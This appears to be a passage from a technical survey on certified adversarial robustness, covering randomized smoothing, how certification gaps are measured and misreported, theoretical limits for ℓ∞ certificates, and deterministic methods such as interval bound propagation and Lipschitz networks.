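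At a failure probability of 0.001, a vote over ten copies can certify a radius of only about $0.003\sigma$, even if it is unanimous. PREDICT would abstain on every image, because a fair coin gives ten identical results 0.2% of the time, more than the 0.1% allowed. Maho and colleagues therefore used a plain majority vote, which always returns an answer but does not limit the probability of error to 0.1%.

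The black-box attackers needed changes at least 30 times as long as the certified radii, but this is weak evidence of robustness at those distances. Their changes averaged 12 or more in ℓ2 length, whereas Cohen and colleagues, with access to the network, fooled a noise-trained classifier at the same $\sigma$ on more than half of its certified images with changes shorter than 2. Most of the difference probably comes from how little the black-box attackers can see.

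The advantage of small votes may not last either, because an attacker can submit the same image ten times and combine the answers. This locates the boundary much more reliably but takes ten times as many queries. Small votes also introduce errors. If the right class has a 60% share at some input, $g$ is correct there, but a vote over ten noisy copies returns a wrong majority up to 17% of the time. Submitting that input ten times gives up to an 84% chance of at least one wrong answer.

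A smoothed classifier's answers are random, so Maho and colleagues propose defining an adversarial example by the probability that the deployed system misclassifies it. If the attacker wants a wrong answer at least 80% of the time, the chance that each vote goes to the right class has to fall to about a third with ten votes, or about 45% with 100. In their tests, requiring 80% instead of 50% made the necessary perturbations only slightly larger.

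### How a gap can be misreported

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) shows how much the reported gap can depend on the way it is measured. The paper certifies language models that read a description of a network connection and label it as normal or as a type of attack. The smoothing adds noise only to the features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers, so the certificate covers ℓ2 changes to those features.

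To check the certificates, Li generated adversarial examples with PGD against a different model, based on decision trees, and submitted them to the smoothed language models. The table shows the results for attacks that could change each feature by up to 0.05.

| | CIC-IDS-2018 data | HIKARI-2021 data |
|---|---|---|
| Reported empirical robustness | 91.4% | 98.4% |
| Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 | 67.5% | 81.7% |
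| Difference in percentage points | 23.9 | 16.7 |

Empirical robustness is a share of the connections that the model classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy is a share of all connections. The smoothed models correctly classified about 79% of the first dataset and 88% of the second before the attack. As shares of all connections, the empirical figures are roughly 72% and 87%, which reduces the gap between empirical and certified accuracy to about five points on each dataset.

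The norms differ too. Changing each of 14 features by 0.05 produces an ℓ2 change of 0.187, nearly four times the certified radius of 0.05. Li also reports certified accuracy of 55% on the first dataset and 65% on the second at the ℓ2 radius that covers the whole ℓ∞ attack. When both the norms and the denominators match, the gaps are about 17 and 22 points. On the second dataset, the two mistakes had partly cancelled, so correcting only one would have been misleading.

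Even the corrected gaps were measured with a weak attack. It reuses adversarial examples made for another model, which work only if the two models share the same weakness. Without smoothing, the attack changed at most 19% of the correct predictions on the first dataset and 5% on the second. On the second dataset, it also succeeded less often when it could change each feature by up to 0.15 than by up to 0.05. A competent attacker never does worse with more room, because the larger limit still allows every change that the smaller one did. PGD cannot run directly on a model that reads numbers as text, but an attacker could instead submit many candidate changes and keep the ones that work.

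Li acknowledges the mismatched denominators and norms and presents the test as a consistency check, not as proof that the certificates are valid. Li's explanation for the gap, that certification used only 200 noisy copies, is less convincing because using 1,000 copies raised certified accuracy by an average of just 1.2 points, and by 4.1 points at most.

### What a fair measurement needs

A fair comparison of certified and empirical accuracy for smoothed classifiers uses the same $\sigma$ for both, as well as the same network, norm, radius and test set. Salman and colleagues plot the highest certified accuracy and the highest empirical accuracy at each radius among models with four noise levels. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but the distance between the two curves need not be the gap of any one model. At a radius of 0.5, for example, the sampling ceiling prevents a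 model with $\sigma=0.12$ from certifying any input. If that model had the highest empirical accuracy, the plot would compare that accuracy with the certified accuracy of a different model.

Certified and empirical accuracy should treat abstentions the same way. Salman and colleagues count an abstention under attack as a failure, and found that empirical accuracy rises with the number of votes because abstentions become rarer. They used 100,000 votes, which leaves few abstentions. With 100 votes, an attacker could force many abstentions just inside the certified radius, and empirical accuracy could fall below certified accuracy even though every certificate was valid. Reporting wrong answers and abstentions separately avoids this confusion.

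The attack should target the averaged prediction, and the evaluator should add noise samples, steps and starting points until accuracy stops falling. Two checks that take little compute can expose a broken attack. The attack's success rate should never fall as the radius grows, and it should fool an undefended network almost every time at the usual radii. The evaluator should judge success by a large vote on fresh noise, because a single wrong answer from a small vote may be due to chance.

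Saving compute is not a good reason to use a weak attack. Certifying one image takes about 100,000 forward passes. A SmoothAdv attack with 20 steps and 128 samples takes 2,560 forward passes and as many backward passes, each requiring roughly as much compute as two forward passes. Ten such attacks from different starting points would still take less compute than one certificate.

Evaluators should also publish the result for each image so that others can test the undecided ones with a new attack or a tighter proof without repeating the whole experiment.

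### Certificates without labels

Cullen and colleagues argue that an adversarial example can also have a certificate, and that a deployed system has no labels with which to detect it. With smoothing, the attacker only has to move the input far enough past the decision boundary. Suppose a linear classifier with two classes is smoothed with $\sigma=0.5$, and the right class gets 90% of the vote on some input. That input is 0.64 from the boundary. If the attacker moves it 1.28 straight across the boundary, the wrong class gets 90% of the vote, and CERTIFY returns the same radius as for the original.

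Certified adversarial examples require larger changes than ordinary ones. If two inputs have valid certificates for different classes, their certified regions cannot overlap, because $g$ would have to return both classes at any shared point. An attacker who starts from an input with certified radius $R$ and wants a wrong answer with certified radius $R'$ must therefore change the input by a distance of at least $R+R'$.

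An operator can use this by refusing any input with a certified radius below some minimum. In the linear example, a minimum of 0.5 raises the change the attacker needs from 0.64 to 1.14. But this would also turn away many honest users. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained at $\sigma=0.5$ is right on 66% of unaltered images but certifies only 43% at a radius of 0.5, so the rule would reject about a third of its correct answers.

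Cullen and colleagues accept that altered inputs may tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie close to a boundary, and that operators could use the radius to rank inputs by risk. But they point out that no theory supports this ranking. An attacker willing to make a larger change can also obtain a larger radius. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable signal for an operator.

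A certified radius is not evidence that a classifier is accurate. At $\sigma=0.5$, a constant classifier that gives one class 75% of the vote everywhere has a certified radius of 0.34 on every input, including those it misclassifies.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, as their own earlier work found, and recommend that only trusted users see them. A published radius marks out a region that contains no adversarial examples, so an attacker can search elsewhere. However, an attacker who has the network's weights can run CERTIFY to compute the radii, and robustness researchers usually assume such an attacker. Withholding the radii mainly hinders people who can only query the system and would need a great many queries to estimate them.

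They agree that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to mislead users into thinking that a system needs no other protection. An organisation that stops monitoring its inputs because it has bought a certified model could end up less secure than before. They answer the objection that certification is still a tool for specialists by saying that people without the technical background will eventually make decisions based on it.

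This answer depends on how people behave, which Cullen and colleagues do not measure. They note that researchers in differential privacy have begun to study how explanations of a privacy mechanism affect users' confidence in it, and they call for similar work on certification. Their objection does not affect the mathematics, and they accept that a certificate still holds against attackers who stay within a known limit smaller than the radius. Whether such certificates make an organisation safer depends on whether it can justify that limit and keeps its other defences in place.

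## Why certified accuracy falls below measured robustness

For a single smoothed classifier, the certification gap is the sum of three differences. The attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, the top-class probability $p_A$ may contain too little information to prove robustness that exists, and CERTIFY only estimates $p_A$ from a finite sample. At a given radius, let $E$ be the empirical robust accuracy, $T$ the true robust accuracy, $C^*$ the share of images that the radius theorem would certify if we knew every $p_A$ exactly, and $C$ the certified accuracy that CERTIFY reports. Then

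$$E-C=\underbrace{(E-T)}_{\text{attack weakness}}+\underbrace{(T-C^*)}_{\text{information slack}}+\underbrace{(C^*-C)}_{\text{sampling slack}}.$$

### The size of each part

In the earlier example of 100 test images, an attack left 65 correctly classified and the method certified 50. Suppose 60 are truly robust, and the method would certify 52 if it knew $p_A$ exactly for each image. The 15-point gap then consists of 5 points of attack weakness (65 − 60), 8 of information slack (60 − 52) and 2 of sampling slack (52 − 50). A better attack could remove only the 5 points, and more samples could remove only the 2. Removing the other 8 requires a proof that uses more information about the base classifier $f$.

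Sampling slack is the only part of the gap that we can measure directly, by certifying again with more samples. It is usually small. At $\sigma=0.5$ and a radius of 0.5, the exact certificate requires a vote share above 84.1%, while CERTIFY with 100,000 samples requires an observed share of about 84.5%. Only images with vote shares near these values are affected. At radii beyond the sampling ceiling, however, CERTIFY loses every image that the exact certificate would cover.

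Attack weakness and information slack are hard to separate because nobody can compute $T$ for a large network. The attack by Cohen and colleagues shows only that, for about half of the certified images, the true radius is less than twice the certified one.

Papers often compare the empirical accuracy of one model with the certified accuracy of another, which adds a fourth difference:

$$E_1-C_2=(E_1-E_2)+(E_2-C_2).$$

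A certification gap is the difference between the empirical robust accuracy and the certified accuracy of the same model. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The classifier that Cohen and colleagues smoothed at $\sigma=1$ has a certified accuracy of at most 14% at that radius, by a conversion explained below. The difference is at least 61 points. But the smoothed classifier is right on only 47% of unaltered images, so its empirical robust accuracy cannot exceed 47%. At least 28 of the 61 points therefore come from comparing two different models.

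### A slab and a half-space

A simple example shows where information slack comes from. Suppose a two-class classifier $f$ returns class $A$ only between two parallel walls, and $x$ is halfway between them. Each wall is $1.645\sigma$ from $x$, so 5% of the noise falls beyond each one and $p_A=0.9$. The radius theorem then certifies a radius of $1.28\sigma$.

If the input moves a distance $s$ straight towards one wall, the vote share of $A$ becomes

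$$\Phi\!\left(1.645-\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1.645-\frac{s}{\sigma}\right).$$

At $s=1.28\sigma$, class $A$ has 64% of the vote. Its share falls to 50% only at about $1.64\sigma$, and moving parallel to the walls doesn't change it. The true radius is therefore 28% larger than the certified one. With $\sigma=0.5$, the true radius is 0.82 and the certified radius is 0.64. At a radius of 0.75, this image would count towards true robust accuracy but not towards certified accuracy, however many samples we drew.

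When $p_A$ is 0.9, the theorem cannot certify a radius larger than $1.28\sigma$, because a classifier with a flat decision boundary at that distance from the input could have the same $p_A$. That classifier would return $A$ everywhere on the input's side of the boundary and another class beyond it, so its smoothed version would change its answer at the boundary.

The slack can be much larger than this. Suppose $f$ returns $A$ inside a ball around $x$ that contains 90% of the noise. Moving the input by $\delta$ raises the average squared distance of its noisy copies from $x$ by only $\|\delta\|^2$, which is small compared with the squared length of the noise. So on a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 coordinates, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer up to a distance of about $10\sigma$. The theorem certifies only $1.28\sigma$, because $p_A$ is still 0.9.

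### Certificates that use the gradient

The slab and the half-space have the same vote share at $x$, but a small step changes it differently. The half-space's vote share falls at a rate of $0.175/\sigma$ as the input moves towards its boundary. For the slab the rate is zero, because the votes gained at one boundary balance those lost at the other. Measuring the gradient of the vote share would therefore distinguish the two.

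If we repeat the worst-case argument with the gradient also fixed, the worst region for $A$ contains the points at which the ratio of the two noise densities lies below a straight line instead of a constant. The ratio is an exponential curve along the direction of $\delta$, and such a curve can lie below a line only on an interval. The worst region is therefore a slab, and if the gradient is zero, its walls are equally far from $x$. For $p_A=0.9$, this is the slab in the example, so the certificate grows to $1.64\sigma$ and the information slack disappears.

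The gain is largest when the gradient is zero, but even then it shrinks as the vote becomes more one-sided, from 28% at $p_A=0.9$ to 11% at 0.99 and 6% at 0.999. The ball has a zero gradient, so this method would certify a radius of $1.64\sigma$, while the true radius is about $10\sigma$.

In 2020, Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues, and separately Alexander Levine and colleagues, published certificates based on gradients, known as higher-order or second-order certificates. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the improvement in practice as relatively marginal and reports that it takes many samples. In principle, derivatives of every order at $x$ would determine the smoothed classifier everywhere, but according to *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022), even first derivatives take a great deal of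 computation to estimate.

### Double sampling

Li and colleagues use a second vote share instead of a gradient. They draw noise from two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, and measure how often $f$ returns $A$ under each. The smoothed classifier still uses only $P$, so the extra measurement does not change its answers. The certificate uses the lowest vote share that $A$ could have at $x+\delta$ under $P$, across all base classifiers that match both measured shares. Finding this minimum is a linear optimisation problem with one variable for every point of the input space, but its dual, an equivalent problem, has only two variables and can be solved quickly by binary search.

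In the ball example, $Q$ could be the same noise with every draw outside the ball discarded. $A$ would then win every vote under $Q$. Together with $p_A=0.9$, this implies that $f$ returns $A$ throughout the ball and nowhere else, apart from regions too small to affect a vote. The certificate would therefore equal the true radius. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two classes. One extra distribution is enough if its support is exactly the region where $f$ returns a given class, but nobody knows this region for a real network.

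Finite sampling also removes much of the benefit. Even if all 50,000 samples from $Q$ get the same vote, the classifier could still err on about 0.015% of the noise. In the worst case, these errors fall where they do the most harm, which by a rough calculation reduces the certified radius for the ball to about a third of the true radius.

The choice of noise matters too. In high dimensions, all draws of standard Gaussian noise have nearly the same length. On a CIFAR-10 image, 90% of draws have ℓ2 lengths between 27.1 and 28.3 at $\sigma=0.5$, and between 21.7 and 22.6 at $\sigma=0.4$. These ranges do not overlap, so measuring the vote at $\sigma=0.4$ reveals almost nothing about how $f$ behaves on noise at $\sigma=0.5$. Li and colleagues therefore smooth with a generalised Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

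$$\|\epsilon\|^{-2k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\epsilon\|^2}{2\sigma'^2}\right).$$

The value of $\sigma'$ makes the average squared length of the noise the same as for ordinary Gaussian noise. With the $k$ chosen for CIFAR-10 and $\sigma=0.5$, 90% of lengths fall between 18 and 37, so two such distributions overlap much more than two ordinary Gaussians do.

With this noise, they prove that the certified ℓ2 radius is at least $0.02\sigma\sqrt d$ when the number of coordinates $d$ is large enough. The proof assumes that $f$ makes no errors on the shortest draws of Gaussian noise, which make up a fixed share of all draws. They call this assumption concentration and find that it may hold for a significant portion of ImageNet inputs. A finite sample can only show that errors are rare, and in their simulations, allowing for rare errors quickly suppresses the radius's growth with $\sqrt d$.

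The double sampling experiments take the usual 100,000 samples, half from each distribution, so they need no more runs of the network than CERTIFY. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the best of three noise levels at each radius.

| Training and certificate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation, standard | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
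| Noise augmentation, double sampling | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| Consistency regularisation, standard | 49.8% | 36.8% | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| Consistency regularisation, double sampling | 52.4% | 39.3% | 22.6% | 10.4% |

With noise augmentation, double sampling certifies 18.7% of images at a radius of 2.0, while the standard certificate reaches the same share at about 1.7. The gain is slight at a radius of 0.5, where the standard certificate matches double sampling's share at 0.47. On CIFAR-10, double sampling raised certified accuracy by about two to three percentage points on average.

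In another test, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius for networks trained on standard Gaussian noise but smoothed with generalised Gaussian noise. When training and smoothing both used generalised noise, the standard certificate improved and most of double sampling's advantage disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest training networks specifically for double sampling.

"Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing" reports that standard Gaussian smoothing with strong training and the ordinary certificate does as well as double sampling or slightly better. Double sampling reduces the information slack of a classifier smoothed with generalised noise, but that classifier has not yet outperformed the best Gaussian-smoothed one overall.

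### Probing with many noise distributions

To study how far this approach could go, Ettedgui and colleagues define the perfect certificate for a given classifier and distance as the lowest vote share that the top class has after any change up to that distance. A noise-based certificate is the lowest share possible for any classifier that matches the votes measured under a chosen set of noise distributions. The difference between the two is the information slack, expressed as a vote share. Adding a distribution to the set can shrink this difference but never increase it, because each new measurement can only rule out classifiers.

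The main example uses uniform noise inside a ball, with a narrow cone of the wrong class whose tip touches the input. The gap between the smoothed classifier's certified and actual robustness grows as the cone narrows. In the limit the cone has no volume, so the right class wins every vote at every input. The standard certificate must still be computed as if $f$ returned the wrong class at every point outside the ball. When the input moves by half the ball's radius, the certificate guarantees the right class 63% of the vote in three dimensions and practically nothing in 3,072.

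Part of this decline comes from holding the ball's radius fixed, because the noise in each coordinate then shrinks as the dimension grows. If the radius grows with $\sqrt d$ to keep that noise constant, the certificate in 3,072 dimensions still guarantees 62% after a change whose length equals the standard deviation of one coordinate.

Ettedgui and colleagues tested whether the standard certificate for uniform noise was the best possible on three CIFAR-10 networks. Their theory implies that if it is the best possible at an input, a slightly larger ball of noise must lower the vote share. They used balls of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, then increased each radius by 0.05. The share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the standard certificate was not the best possible for them. This proportion is a rough estimate, because sampling error could decide which share comes out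 higher when the two are almost equal. The test does not measure how much certified radius was lost.

Their central theorem is that a finite set of noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as we like to the perfect one. The proof divides the input space into small cubes and measures the vote under uniform noise in each. As the cubes shrink, those that lie entirely within $A$'s region fill nearly all of it. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension, so ten divisions per coordinate would give $10^{3072}$ cubes for a CIFAR-10 image.

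Prior knowledge about $f$ can greatly reduce the number of noise distributions needed to compute the perfect certificate. If we know that the decision boundary is a cone with its tip at the input, noise from two concentric balls is enough to find the cone's angle and compute that certificate. But the result is valid only if the boundary has that shape, whereas the standard certificate holds for any $f$.

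The remaining obstacle is finding the worst-case classifier when there are many measurements. Ettedgui and colleagues simplify parts of this calculation but call the rest a difficult optimisation problem. Their work is theoretical, so there is not yet a practical gain in radius to compare with the computation required.

### Converting between norms

A Gaussian certificate covers ℓ2 changes, while most published attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use ℓ∞. To cover every ℓ∞ change of size $\varepsilon$, the ℓ2 radius must exceed the length of the longest such change, which moves all $d$ coordinates by $\varepsilon$:

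$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

For 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so even 4/255 requires

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{4}{255}\approx 6.1.$$

Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, about half the required radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is $3.81\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. A radius of 6.1 therefore needs a noise level of at least 1.6, on pixels that run from 0 to 1.

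Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius divides it by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33/255 on ImageNet, a third of one brightness level. The smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that certifies 42% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore also certifies at least 42% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. The classifier with $\sigma=1$ certifies 14% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, so it certifies at most 14% at 8/255.

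Enclosing the cube of allowed changes in an ℓ2 ball is the best conversion possible for Gaussian noise when only $p_A$ is known, even though the ball also contains changes that move one coordinate by 1.74, more than the full range of a pixel. The boundary of the worst-case half-space may be perpendicular to the direction of a corner of the cube, where every coordinate changes by the maximum amount. The boundary is then exactly as far away as the conversion assumes.

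### Attackers who use another norm

An attacker limited in ℓ∞ can easily leave the region that an ℓ2 certificate covers. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to 8/255. The certificate applies as long as the attacker changes at most 254 of the 3,072 coordinates. Changing them all by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well outside the certified region. If this attack succeeds, the certificate is still correct, since it doesn't cover changes that long.

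Conversely, a certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 does not cover an ℓ2 change of 0.5 that moves a single coordinate by 127 levels.

The inequality between certified and empirical accuracy also fails when the norms differ. A classifier could have a certified accuracy of 43% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and an empirical accuracy of 20% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with both figures correct. Subtracting the certified figure from the empirical one would then give a negative gap. A valid comparison with the ℓ∞ figure would use the certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

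### Why other noise does not solve the ℓ∞ problem

Dividing by $\sqrt d$ shrinks the certified radius so much that researchers looked for noise that would suit ℓ∞ changes directly. Matching the noise to the norm had worked for ℓ1, where *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 from 40% with Laplace noise to 49% with uniform noise in a cube. But for ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, cube-shaped noise did worse than noise spread equally in all directions, such as Gaussian noise. Three papers from 2020 prove limits that explain this difficulty, each under different assumptions.

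Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric about zero and continuous, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p_A$ is at least one half and $p_B$ is the runner-up's probability, the largest ℓ∞ radius that holds for every base classifier with these probabilities satisfies

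$$R_\infty\le\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

The proof constructs a base classifier that sums the coordinates and returns $A$ if the sum is below a threshold. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt d$, because the independent noise terms partly cancel. An attacker who raises every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ raises the sum by $\varepsilon d$. A change of order $\sigma/\sqrt d$ per coordinate is therefore enough to overcome the noise, whatever its distribution.

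At $p_A=0.9$, $p_B=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 2.9/255 on CIFAR-10, and no noise of this kind can certify more than 5.1/255. Uniform noise in a cube is far worse. If the cube extends a distance $b$ from its centre in each coordinate, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below $2b/d$, however one-sided the vote. At the same $\sigma$, that bound is about 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10.

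Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independent coordinates. They allow any noise distribution, as long as every image receives the same one. They require that, for every base classifier, the prediction survive all ℓ∞ changes up to $\varepsilon$ whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a margin $m$. They then prove that the average squared noise per coordinate is at least

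$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-m}{m^2}.$$

The proof first shows that no test can distinguish the noise from a copy shifted by an allowed change with an advantage greater than $m$, because such a test could be used as a base classifier that breaks the guarantee. The noise must therefore be spread out along each allowed change, over a distance comparable with the change's length. A change that moves every coordinate by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ has an ℓ2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Allowed changes are about this long in at least $d/2$ perpendicular directions, and the noise must be spread out along all of them. Adding up the squares with Pythagoras' theorem gives the bound. Blum and colleagues also show that at least 99% of the coordinates need noise that grows in this way, so the noise cannot be confined to a few pixels.

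The table compares these bounds by the noise per coordinate needed to certify an image on which one of two classes gets 75% of the vote, again with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, sufficient | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Independent coordinates, at least | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Any fixed distribution, at least | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The middle row practically rules out independent noise at this vote share, because Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet accuracy had already fallen to 44% at $\sigma=1$. The last row rules out nothing at these image sizes. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, so the true requirement is probably higher, but their theorem proves only that the noise must become overwhelming at some larger dimension.

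Yang and colleagues go further and let the noise distribution vary arbitrarily from one input to another. They call a smoothing scheme useful if it is robust and at least minimally accurate. It is robust if a class with at least a stated majority at one input keeps at least half of the vote at every input within distance $\varepsilon$. It is minimally accurate if, for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier has noticeably different vote shares at them. If the required majority is small enough relative to this difference, $\varepsilon$ can be at most of order $1/\sqrt d$ for ℓ∞ changes. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, it cannot grow with the dimension.

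Their proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to noise distributions. Robustness means that nearby inputs have similar distributions, and accuracy means that distant inputs have different ones, so the map must roughly preserve distances. A property called cotype makes this impossible for ℓ∞. If $d$ changes each move a different coordinate by 1, their sum has an ℓ∞ size of 1 whatever their signs. In the space of distributions, sums of $d$ unit steps with random signs typically have a length of order $\sqrt d$. The map must therefore distort some distances by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on $d$, so another distribution could improve the radius only by a constant factor.

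### What the limits leave possible

All three theorems concern guarantees that hold for every base classifier with the given vote shares, so they do not show that a particular smoothed classifier is vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. Its true radius may be much larger than the limit, and the difference is then information slack.

A certificate that uses more than class probabilities can exceed these limits. Under the concentration assumption, the ℓ2 radius of Li and colleagues grows with $\sqrt d$, so dividing it by $\sqrt d$ gives an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink as $d$ grows. Yang and colleagues point to an earlier method by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues that uses more information from the base classifier, but report that it is 100 times slower than methods based on $p_A$. According to Ettedgui and colleagues, its certificates are only slightly better.

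Yang and colleagues prove their result for two classes, which also leaves open whether a scheme designed for many classes could do better. Current certificates would not benefit, because they bound the top class and the runner-up separately.

Another option is to use much more noise on large images, if the classifier can tolerate it. In the pixel-averaging construction by Cohen and colleagues, doubling an image's width and height doubles both the noise level and the ℓ2 radius. Because $\sqrt d$ also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This is consistent with the theorems, since the noise grows exactly as Kumar and colleagues and Blum and colleagues say it must, and the scheme eventually violates the accuracy condition of Yang and colleagues.

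That condition, which they regard as very mild, is stricter than it sounds for ℓ∞. Two images are a distance of 1 apart if they differ only in one pixel that is black in one and white in the other. The condition requires some base classifier to tell them apart through the noise, which an ordinary image classifier never needs to do. Whether heavy noise ruins accuracy depends on how much information neighbouring pixels share. Averaging them helps when a small version of the image is enough to recognise the class, but not when the class depends on fine detail.

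## Smoothing compared with deterministic certificates and adversarial training

Smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box and needs thousands of runs per certificate. Deterministic methods use the network's weights to calculate how much its scores can change. Bound propagation tracks the set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer, mostly for ℓ∞ changes to the input. Lipschitz networks limit the sensitivity of every layer in advance, mostly for ℓ2 changes. Neither method uses random sampling, so their certificates have no failure probability, but both work well only on networks trained for the purpose.

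### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. For an ℓ∞ radius of $\varepsilon$, each input coordinate starts with an interval of half-width $\varepsilon$ around its value. A layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns intervals with centres $c$ and half-widths $\rho$ into new ones with

$$\text{centres } Wc+b \quad\text{and}\quad \text{half-widths } |W|\rho,$$

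where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to both limits and moves on to the next layer. At the end it has a lower limit on the margin between the right class and each rival, and it certifies the image if all of these limits are positive. IBP is the least expensive bounding method, according to De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. It takes two matrix multiplications per layer where an ordinary run takes one.

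The intervals are often far too wide, because IBP bounds each unit separately even when the units depend on the same input. Suppose an input $v$ can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes $v$, another computes $v-0.1$, and the margin is the first minus the second, so it is always 0.1. But IBP uses only the range of each unit, which is 0.4 to 0.6 for the first and 0.3 to 0.5 for the second. Its lower limit on the margin is therefore $0.4-0.5=-0.1$, and it cannot certify the input.

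Linear bounds avoid this error because they express each unit as a function of the input, so $v$ cancels and the margin comes out as exactly 0.1. They become inexact when a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive. If that input can range from −1 to 1, the tightest straight line above the ReLU is $(z+1)/2$, which gives 0.5 at $z=0$, where the true output is 0. Complete verifiers handle such a unit by splitting the problem into a negative and a positive case, because the ReLU is linear in each. This procedure, called branch and bound, can need about a million cases for 20 units.

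### Training on the bounds

De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that these verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Certified training addresses this by putting the bounds into the training loss. Adversarial training uses the margin at an adversarial example, which may be larger than the worst-case margin. Certified training can instead use IBP's lower bound, which is never larger than the worst-case margin. If this loss is low enough, the image has a certificate.

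Networks trained only on IBP bounds are easy to certify but lose a lot of clean accuracy. The example above suggests that this is because IBP penalises a network for subtracting two features that rise and fall together, even if the margin never changes. Training on these bounds therefore discourages combinations of features that may be useful and stable. IBP has nevertheless outperformed tighter bounds in training, which De Palma attributes to its smoother loss, which is easier to minimise.

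The best current methods for ℓ∞ mix the two margins. One of them, CC-IBP, trains on

$$(1-\alpha)\,M_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,M_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $M_{\text{attack}}$ is the margin at an adversarial example, $M_{\text{IBP}}$ is IBP's lower limit, and $\alpha$ (here a mixing weight, not a failure probability) runs from 0 to 1. If the attack leaves a margin of 2 and IBP's limit is −6, then $\alpha=0.1$ gives 1.2 and $\alpha=0.5$ gives −2. A small $\alpha$ keeps training close to adversarial training while still discouraging very wide intervals. Branch and bound then certifies the finished network with tighter bounds than IBP's.

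De Palma adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The student trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for the squared distance between its features (the inputs to the last layer) and the teacher's. The penalty uses the same mixture of attacks and interval bounds. De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, and the students have much higher certified accuracy than their teachers. Since the student's architecture is unchanged, some of the accuracy loss usual in certified training seems to come from how the network learns rather than from the need for a certificate.

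*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that focusing only on better verifiers is too narrow, because the best certified training gave much higher certified accuracy than adversarial training followed by certification. Better certified training methods may still fail on the same images, since *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of deterministic certified training for ℓ∞, found that models trained with different methods share many of their mistakes. It also found that these models handle some common kinds of image corruption well.

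### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network's list of class scores $F$ has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, so moving the input by an ℓ2 distance $r$ moves the list by at most $Lr$. If $A$ is the top class and $B$ the runner-up, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{F_A(x)-F_B(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The $\sqrt2$ appears because the smallest change that closes the gap between the two scores lowers one and raises the other by half the gap. Suppose $L=1$ and the top scores are 3.0 and 2.5. Moving each score by 0.25 changes the list of scores by $\sqrt{0.25^2+0.25^2}\approx 0.35$, so no change to the input shorter than 0.35 can alter the prediction. With $L=10$, the certified radius for the same scores would be 0.035.

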